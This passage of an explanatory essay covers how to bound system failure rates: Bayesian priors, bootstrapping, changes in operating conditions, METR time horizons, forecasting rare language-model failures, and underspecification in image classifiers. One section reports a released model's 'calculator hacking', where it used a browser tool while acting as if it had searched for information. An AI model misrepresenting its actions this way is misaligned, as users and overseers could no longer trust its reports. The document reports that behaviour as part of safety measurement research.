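Suppose the supplier of the sorting machine is 80% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and runs 1,000 parcels without failure. A machine that fails on 1 in 10,000 parcels would pass this test with probability 0.9999^1000, about 0.905, and one that fails on 1 in 1,000 would pass with probability 0.999^1000, about 0.368. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.724 and 0.074, so the confidence in the claim is 0.724/0.798, or about 91%. The classical calculation uses only the test results and gives a confidence of 1 − 0.368, or about 63%.

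The 91% is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior, while the 63% describes how severe the test was. The supplier was already 80% confident in the claim before testing any parcels, since a machine that meets 1 in 10,000 also meets 1 in 1,000. The tests added 11 percentage points. With other priors and the same two failure rates, the formula gives the following results.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Confidence in 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
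|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 91% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 96% | 830 |

A weak prior requires more tests than no prior, since the classical rule requires only 3,000. Zhao and colleagues found the same for driverless cars. With 10% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it would take 476 million fatality-free miles to show that they are at least as safe as people, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 90% prior confidence, it would take 69 million.

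A failure greatly weakens a conservative claim, because the worst-case prior then moves the favourable probability from ε to the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, at which a failure would be extremely unlikely. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the required distance to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion under a conventional uniform prior.

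The prior also limits how strict a bound the tests can support. In the example, no number of successful tests would justify a bound stricter than 1 in 10,000, because all the favourable probability might be at exactly that rate. An assessor who wants to claim 1 in 20,000 first needs a reason to change the prior so that it supports that bound.

A great deal therefore depends on how the 80% is estimated. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be sound after long use, and then allowing for doubts about those data. Such a record builds confidence slowly. According to a formula given by Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes give 80%, eight give 90%,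 and 98 give 99%. A system counts as a success only if long operation has shown that it reached the required level, and the new system has to resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of that resemblance for software.

Choosing a conservative shape for the prior does not protect against a false prior. If the supplier's engineers never thought of reflective packaging, their design reviews may have missed it just as their tests did, and combining the two yields a higher number without any evidence about such packaging. The formula also assumes that the operational profile stays the same, although *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the method to a change of conditions.

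### Confidence in instalments

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might amount to about 1,000. It proposes that an aircraft maker first seek confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, rather than for the model's whole career. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. This method is called bootstrapping.

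In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, a system has to survive a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year. They assume 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, and they say that, under conservative Bayesian inference, a system that completes a test without failure will then probably run without failure for ten times as long. A failure-free test of 10,000 hours therefore covers the first year.

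We can check how likely. Let s be the probability that a faulty system survives the 10,000 hours of testing. If its failure rate stays constant, it survives both the tests and the first year with probability s^11. The chance of a clean first year after clean tests is then

(0.95 + 0.05 s^11) / (0.95 + 0.05 s)

Nobody knows s, so a conservative assessor takes it to be about 0.78, the value that makes the fraction smallest. The result is 96.4%. The assessor could have claimed 95% without any tests, so here too nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. An aviation regulator would presumably not accept a 3.6% chance of a catastrophic failure, and a stricter target requires a stronger prior.

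Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and growing experience. Littlewood and Strigini's formula supports his objection, since without a prior, there is an even chance of a failure in the next period as long as the whole record so far. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, but he also points out that early users take a greater risk. If the fleet in the example flies 200,000 hours in its second year, twice as many as in its first, the worst-case chance of a failure that year is 1.9%, just over half the first year's. The limit on the risk per hour is therefore almost four times as high for first-year passengers as for second-year ones.

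Bloomfield and Rushby concede this difference but regard it as ethically acceptable, because the estimated risk is tolerable from the first day and experience then reduces it further. Their reply works if the initial confidence is sound. However, they consider it infeasible to understand machine-learning components well enough to justify that confidence, so Koopman's objection still largely applies to cars that depend on such components to see the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could instead come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify, such as one that stops the car.

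Growth can also create failures that a small fleet could never have revealed, such as the overload of Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout. Bootstrapping assumes that the next period resembles the last, but it adds vehicles in every period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a recent scheme that at least limits the exposure by making each stage of deployment depend on a conservative bound on the chance of a failure-free period of fixed length.

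A failure along the way breaks the clean record that the next step depends on. Airlines and regulators respond by investigating every incident and correcting its cause, and in extreme cases the American regulator grounds a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying. Repairs probably improve the average fleet over decades, but Littlewood's advice to start counting again after each repair still applies to an assessor who must certify one repaired program next month, because the assessor can't assume that this repair was among the good ones.

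### How reliability limits what an AI agent can do

A higher minimum restricts AI agents to shorter tasks, even at much lower levels of reliability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. An agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its probability of success to the experts' time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

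METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Someone who can accept failure half the time can give it tasks that would take an expert a little over two hours. A higher success rate requires shorter tasks, and how much shorter depends on the curve relating success to task length. METR uses a logistic curve, on which the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly as the logarithm of the task length rises. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1 and odds of 99% are 99 to 1, so on a logarithmic scale the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as far below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is. Suppose, for illustration, that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or about 27 minutes. The 99% horizon would then be about 40 seconds.

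METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at even a single task length would take about 300 runs without a failure, whereas METR runs each task six times. Long horizons are also hard to measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the new values mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error, but those margins are for horizons that allow frequent failure.

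A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose tasks all fell in the failing third would get nothing useful from the model, however often they tried, while another user with tasks of the same length might never see it fail.

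## How much of a tested reliability survives a change of conditions?

The sorting machine's failure rate rises from 0.74 per 1,000 at depot A to 2.54 at depot B only because the mix of parcels changes. An assessor who knows only the average from the tests and roughly how the new conditions differ can't calculate the rate at depot B, but can calculate an upper limit for it.

### Two bounds on the new failure rate

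Divide the situations into kinds. Write p for the share of a kind under the old profile, q for its share under the new one, and f for the rate at which the system fails on it. Summing over all kinds gives

old failure rate = Σ p · f

new failure rate = Σ q · f

The calculation uses the same f in both sums, so it assumes the system handles each kind exactly as before. If depot B has dimmer lamps, the machine may misread more boxes there even though boxes are no more common. The assessor then has to count a box under dim lamps as a different kind from a box under bright ones.

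Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a similar weighting into a method for machine-learning classifiers. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong by combining an operational profile with evidence of how often small changes to an input lead to a wrong label. They knew of only two earlier studies that took the profile into account when testing machine-learning components.

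Subtracting one sum from the other gives the change in the failure rate, Σ (q − p) · f. Kinds that have become rarer can only reduce it. A kind that has become more common can add no more than the increase in its share, since no failure rate exceeds 1. The sum of all these increases is the total variation distance between the two profiles. If we call it d, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

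We can also limit the new rate by multiplication. Let c be the largest value of q/p for any kind. Every term q · f is then at most c times p · f, so

new failure rate ≤ c × old failure rate

Between depots A and B, the share of padded bags rises by one percentage point and that of tubes by nine, so d is 10%. The additive bound is about 101 failures per 1,000 parcels. Tubes have the largest ratio, 10, so the ratio bound is 7.4 per 1,000, much closer to the true rate of 2.54. The additive bound is loose because it allows for the machine failing on every extra tube. The results from depot A already rule this out, since failing on every tube there would have caused ten failures per 1,000 parcels.

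The ratio bound works only if every kind in the new profile also occurred in the old one. The mirror-finish foil bags had a share of zero before the clothing retailer started using them. Dividing by zero makes c infinite, so the bound no longer limits anything. This is correct, because a test without foil bags is compatible with any failure rate on them. The additive bound remains finite, since the machine can't fail on more foil bags than there are.

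An assessor can combine the two by using the ratio for familiar kinds and adding the share s of wholly new ones:

new failure rate ≤ c × old failure rate + s

If foil bags made up 0.1% of depot B's traffic and displaced a few of its boxes, the combined bound would be 8.4 failures per 1,000.

### Why a few new situations can outweigh a good test result

Suppose tests have established a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In use, 0.1% of situations are wholly new, and the other 99.9% keep their old proportions. Nobody knows how the system behaves in the new situations, so the bound has to allow for failure in all of them:

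0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011

The guaranteed limit is now about 1.1 failures per 1,000, eleven times the tested rate. The new situations account for about 1.0 of that 1.1. The next table gives the limit, in failures per 1,000, for other combinations.

| Tested failure rate | 0.01% of situations new | 0.1% new | 1% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
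| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.101 | 1.001 | 10.001 |

Once the share of new situations is well above the tested failure rate, further testing in familiar situations hardly lowers the limit on failures. By the rule of three, lowering the tested rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes a hundred times as many failure-free tests. If 0.1% of situations are new, those extra tests lower the limit only from 1.1 to 1.0 per 1,000, whereas halving the share of new situations instead would lower it to 0.6. The stricter the original claim, the smaller the share of new situations needed to undermine it. For an aircraft system with a tested rate of one failure in a billion, one new situation in a million makes the limit about a thousand times higher.

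These limits are worst cases, not forecasts. The machine may read foil bags perfectly, and then its failure rate would hardly change. Knowing even a little about how it handles unfamiliar parcels would help a great deal. If an assessor had good grounds to believe that the machine fails on at most one unfamiliar parcel in ten, the limit in the main example would fall from 1.1 to 0.2 per 1,000.

### Estimating the share of unseen situations

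The bound is only as good as the estimate of s. An assessor who can already observe the new conditions can take a random sample and count how many situations fall outside the kinds tested, without checking whether the system handled them correctly. Often, however, the assessor has observed only the old conditions, and has to estimate the share of situations that didn't turn up from those that did.

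*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines the missing mass as the total probability of all the kinds absent from a random sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on estimating this mass at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives the Good–Turing estimator as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If an assessor sorts 10,000 parcels by type of packaging and 40 are the only one of their type, the estimated chance that the next parcel is of an unseen type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

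We can use the parcels in the sample to estimate how often a parcel outside it will be of a new type. We remove one parcel and check whether its type still occurs among the other 9,999. For the 40 unique parcels it doesn't, so each of them would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. Repeating this for every parcel gives 40 new ones out of 10,000. Linguists have used the same count to estimate how many words a language has, and biologists use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes they need to sequence to find most of the remaining genetic variants.

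If the supplier had tested the machine only on the types of packaging in this sample and found a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit for all parcels would be about 4.1 per 1,000. This limit includes the 0.4% because the tests covered a fixed list of types. If the supplier had instead measured failures on a random sample of all parcels, adding 0.4% would count the same risk twice. The statistical bound would already cover every type on the belt, including types missing from the sample, as long as the profile stays the same.

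The estimate also depends on how the assessor defines a type. If the only types were boxes, bags and tubes, none would appear only once among 10,000 parcels, so the estimated share of unseen types would be zero, and a foil bag would count as a bag. If any difference in size, colour or wear counted as a new type, almost every parcel would be unique, and the estimate would approach 100%. A useful definition groups situations that the system handles alike, but the assessor may not know which those are until something goes wrong.

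The estimate also cannot resolve shares much smaller than one divided by the number of observations. Suppose a single unseen type makes up 1 in 10,000 parcels. There is a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 contains none, in which case the count gives no evidence that the type exists. Showing that the new share is below one in a million requires well over a million observations, much as it would under the rule of three.

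The method's most serious limit is that it assumes an unchanged profile. Although it can estimate how many rare types already on the belt have yet to turn up, it can't predict that a clothing retailer will switch to foil bags next month, because the true share of foil bags is zero until then.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the estimator into software testing to study fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs in search of security flaws. He compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program's code. The chance that the next input exposes a flaw is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species, provided that no earlier input has exposed a flaw and the testing tools can detect one. A client could therefore ask for fuzzing to continue until the chance of a new species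 is below one in 100 million.

Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical open-source programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate with more inputs, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on what earlier ones had found rather than sampling at random from a fixed profile. But the estimated probability applies to the fuzzer's next input. An ordinary user's inputs have a different distribution, and an attacker will look for the inputs that a fuzzer rarely generates.

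A maker of driverless cars could apply the same count to driving scenarios. Suppose engineers describe each encounter at a junction by ten features, such as weather, light and the behaviour of the nearest cyclist, each with five possible values. That allows nearly ten million combinations, so a large share of 10,000 recorded encounters might be unique, and the estimate would suggest that the recordings cover very little. With three features there are only 125 combinations, and the recordings would soon seem to cover everything. In either case, a count made in summer would not predict what the cars will encounter in January.

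### Carrying evidence to a new city or season

The bounds so far allow for the worst in any untested situation. Assessors can often justify a more favourable belief, for example that a new city is no harder to drive in than the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence compatible with an assessor's limited prior beliefs, can use such a belief without treating it as certain.

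Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that has tested its cars in city A and wants to move to city B. With the 90% prior confidence described earlier, its 69 million miles without a death in city A are just enough to claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the company is certain that city B is no worse, it can make the same claim there without further testing. If it is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death in city B. If it is only 80% certain, it needs about 170 million, far more than it drove in city A.

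The requirement in city A was low only because of the strong prior belief about the cars' safety there. For city B, the company has only the weaker belief that conditions are probably no worse. This is why the last figure can make it seem, paradoxically, that the company would do better to ignore city A and start again. Zhao and colleagues advise against simply discarding the old evidence, though they think comparing the results with and without it can be informative.

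They also show that more evidence from city A can eventually make the claim for city B weaker. The worst-case prior gives some probability to the cars being almost perfect in city A but not safe enough in city B. A clean record of moderate length in city A mainly counts against the cars being unsafe in both cities. An extremely long one also makes it more likely that the cars are almost perfect in city A rather than just safe enough, which raises the probability that they are not safe enough in city B. The number of miles needed in city B for 80% certainty therefore falls at first as the record from city A grows, but later rises without limit.

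*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026) changes the season but keeps the city and the car the same. The assessor has evidence from autumn and winter and wants to make a claim about spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Exposure figures support the second belief, since 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

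In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure can replace only about 120 in summer, even though the assessor believes that winter is probably harder. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates, because that evidence can't remove the remaining 10% of doubt about whether summer is no worse.

The paper omits its proof, and the confidence levels it reports seem too high. It states that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises the lowest possible confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, but a prior with four possibilities may give a lower confidence.

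| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | certain failure | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | the same as in winter |
| 10% | zero | just above 1 in 1,000 |

This prior is contrived, but it satisfies all the stated constraints, and after the same evidence it gives a confidence of only 84.7%. About 360 clean summer scenarios on their own would give the same result, so the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth at most about 160 summer ones. The published figure of 120 is within that limit, but it comes from a single example with chosen parameters, so it isn't a reliable general rate for converting winter scenarios to summer ones.

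### What the records leave out

To apply old evidence to new conditions, an assessor needs to know what the system was doing when it succeeded or failed, which a total count of failures doesn't show. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* examines one missing detail, the type of failure. Its example is a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly in a planned manoeuvre or by not intervening when it should.

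The missing labels make no difference until the first failure, but after that they can greatly change how much further evidence is needed. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a single mistake. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who ignores the type of mistake needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions. An assessor who takes it into account needs about ten trillion, a thousand times as many. This assumes that even a good monitor occasionally makes both types of mistake. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors practically never make one type, seeing that type once is such strong evidence of a bad monitor that no finite number of correct decisions is enough.

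An assessor who leaves out the labels may therefore believe that a calculation is cautious when it is far too optimistic, because the method finds the worst case only for the evidence it receives. A total count also can't show how a move would affect the system. For example, a darker city might make the monitor miss more pedestrians without causing more needless braking, and an assessor could predict this only with separate counts of the two errors.

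The paper's sample log also records the circumstances of each decision, such as an urban junction with traffic lights, in daylight, on a dry road, at a certain speed and software version. An assessor needs these labels to work out a failure rate for each kind of situation and then apply a new profile. The paper restricts its results to periods between significant changes in the software or the environment.

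It also covers the case where successive decisions aren't independent. A car that drives for weeks in good weather may build up a long failure-free record that gives little evidence of how it would behave in rain. If the assessor allows for this possibility, worst-case confidence rises at first as the record grows, but eventually falls towards zero, because persistently easy conditions could also explain a very long run without failure.

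### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Heavier use can expose new failures even if the mix of inputs stays the same. If a language model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a service that handles a billion queries will produce about 1,000 such answers. For this reason, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) predicts that events nobody observed during development will become prominent in use.

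Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from small tests. A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses nearly every time may still occasionally produce the unwanted behaviour. They call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. It is much more informative than a single pass or fail, because even in a test with no failures, it can show that some queries came much closer to producing the behaviour than others.

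Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the test, transform each probability p into the score −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and extending the line assumes that it shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then elicit the behavior about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

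They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models in their main experiment on this quantity, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell-shaped distribution. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, but it may be enough to warn a developer about a problem that never appeared in the test.

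The method can only forecast behaviours that someone has defined, because it measures how close each query comes to a specified failure. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt and people may use models in new settings. Their largest simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, so forecasts for billions of queries rely on the line staying straight far beyond the range they checked.

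Later methods measure rare behaviour more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a particular query leads to a harmful answer. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives such answers more often, then sample from it and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

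Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare, extreme behaviour using only a model's responses. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive output and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

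Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, constructed by mapping random numbers to pieces of text. The estimated probabilities varied substantially when they changed that distribution, so they present their figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test new models on real conversations instead. They work at OpenAI, so they could take recent conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next reply. They use the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, which they later measure in the same way. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

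For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the results from actual use. On average, the method was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was closer for 11 of the 20 types. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 types, and the method was closer for eight of those. Its advantage was therefore mostly where rates had changed, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

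The largest error was by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2. To find the cause, they repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use. Most of the large errors remained, which pointed to differences between the test environment and the real service as the cause. Changes in users' conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

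That measured effect of a change in profile is much smaller than a worst-case bound would allow, but it comes from the company's own data on successive versions of the same product over a few months. The analysis also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They caution against treating the results as evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new ways to act.

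Real conversations can also reveal errors that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, before anyone was looking for it. In a later reconstruction, an automated search through simulated replies found it, so the developers could have discovered it before release. But this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the imbalance. They acknowledge that this would still miss failures that depend on a new tool or ability if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

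## Do systems with equal test scores cope equally well with new conditions?

Suppose a second supplier offers the parcel depot a sorting machine that passes the same test as the first machine, with the same failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The depot manager might expect both machines to handle the foil bags about equally well. Two studies of machine-learning models seem to disagree about this. In one, models with equal scores behaved very differently under new conditions. In the other, a model's score on familiar data usually predicted its score on unfamiliar data almost exactly.

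### Equal scores, different behaviour

A neural network starts with partly random settings, which training then adjusts step by step. Engineers control the random choices through a number called the seed. They often treat it as a technicality because changing it barely alters the test score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined whether the seed also matters little in new conditions. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same method, changing only the seed. On the usual test, the copies named 75.9% of the pictures correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

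The researchers then tested the copies on distorted pictures. The average score fell to 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its value on the usual test. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on the usual test and 11 points apart on the pixelated pictures. A copy's usual score was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated pictures.

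D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details of the training then determine which model the developer gets. In the depot, the software might find a label by its brightness, its outline or its printed text. On ordinary parcels all three methods pick out the same rectangle, so they all pass the test. They give different results only when a foil bag reflects the light.

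The problem is more than a mismatch between the test and the job, because that alone should make all copies from the same training process go wrong in the same way, and they don't. Some of the copies that score equally well may therefore already handle the new conditions well, and a developer could perhaps choose one of those without losing any accuracy under ordinary conditions.

Copies with equal average scores can also make different mistakes. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same average score on it, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. But two copies gave different answers to 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 25% of the usual test pictures of the same kinds of object.

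The problem also affects models intended for medical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They then tested the versions on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these pictures than on the standard test, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. For two of the versions, the researchers also compared the predicted probability of disease with how often disease was present. The two versions gave almost the same results with each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different results with the new one.

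This is another reason for Littlewood's advice to start counting again after every change to a program. If the supplier retrains the label reader, the new version may handle foil bags differently from the one the depot has watched for a year, even if it gets the same score on the old test.

### When a familiar score predicts an unfamiliar one

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on pictures from the source of its training data and then on pictures collected under different conditions, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife-camera photographs from new places. A model's accuracy usually fell, but by an amount predictable from its first score. On a suitable scale, the pairs of scores lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models tested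 on a new collection of pictures of the same ten kinds of object as in the original data, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the new scores. For 162 satellite-image models, it accounted for 98.4%.

This is much more regular than the bounds in the previous section would suggest, since those allow the new failure rate to fall anywhere within a wide range. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that could explain the regularity. It uses the probit scale, which expresses an accuracy as a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. In their model the new accuracy is approximately

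probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

Here α is the fraction of the original signal that remains after the change, and γ is the factor by which the noise grows. The change also pushes the data in a random direction. When the data have thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction a particular classifier uses, so the push affects every classifier very little and they all lose accuracy by the same rule.

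In one simulation, Miller and colleagues set α to 0.7 and γ to 1. The formula then gives the following failure rates.

| Failure rate in the test | Failure rate after the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 46 times |

The system with the better test result stays ahead after the change, but it loses much of its lead. A system with a tested failure rate of 0.01% fails 100 times less often in testing than one with a rate of 1%, but only about 11 times less often after the change. The last two rows are only illustrative, because they extend the formula to failure rates far below those of most image classifiers. They still show how a strict minimum for reliability could lose most of its value even when old and new scores are perfectly correlated.

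The explanation assumes that the change is unrelated to the particular model, so it fails if an attacker studies a model and chooses the change that will harm it most. The trend also failed to hold in some cases without an attacker. One set of models was used to detect tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals. Among those with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 95% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy still varied widely after the researchers averaged the results for each kind of model over ten training runs.

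Two similar disturbances can also affect the trend differently. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to pictures, the straight line explained only 44% of the variation in scores. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, the line explained 93%. A tester who had tried one kind of noise might reasonably have expected the other to behave similarly.

### How both findings can hold

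The 2021 comparison covers models with widely different scores, whereas the 50 copies all had nearly the same score. Tested accuracy can therefore help identify which models will do better under new conditions, yet be useless for choosing between models with equal scores. For example, D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier trained on many more pictures. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

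| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT did better than ResNet-50 on every test, by far more than copies of the same model differed from each other. But among copies of either model, the usual score was a poor guide to which would cope best with a given distortion. Similarly, a sorting machine that fails on 1 parcel in 1,000 will probably handle foil bags better than one that fails on 1 in 20, but if both fail on 1 in 1,000, the manager needs other evidence to choose between them.

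### When a higher score goes with worse behaviour

A system with a better test score can even perform worse under new conditions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on the tumour images with different seeds. They retrained the final layer of each 100 times, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

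The pattern became clearer when the researchers trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. Among these classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy on familiar data up to a point and then fell. They also tested five other datasets without the penalty, and in four of them found inverse relations of varying strength between accuracy on familiar and new data.

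Teney and colleagues attribute the trade-off to features that help in one setting and mislead in another. The brightest rectangle on a parcel is one example. If brightness helps the software find faint labels on cardboard, relying on it more will improve the ordinary score but make errors on foil bags more likely. The researchers prove a version of this for a simple linear model, in which adding a misleading feature reduces error on familiar data but increases it on new data if conditions change enough. More training data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because it would contain the same misleading pattern.

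They also explain how earlier researchers could have missed this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the downward trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar scores in familiar conditions but very different scores in new ones. Developers often keep the version that scores best in familiar conditions and discard the rest, including the models that could have revealed the trade-off.

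Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. They informally suggest that scores under familiar and new conditions tend to rise together when the change is small, that this relation weakens or reverses when the change is larger, and that almost nothing carries over when it is extreme. If they are right, test scores are least informative about the largest changes, and nobody can measure the size of an unanticipated change before it happens.

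A guaranteed minimum is therefore safer as an entry requirement than as a way to rank machines. A manager who rejects any machine that fails on more than 1 parcel in 1,000, and then compares the rest on unusual parcels, may lose a little accuracy on ordinary parcels but get a machine that handles unusual ones better. Choosing the machine with the best ordinary score instead may leave the manager with the software that depends most on brightness.

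### Testing AI agents under disturbance

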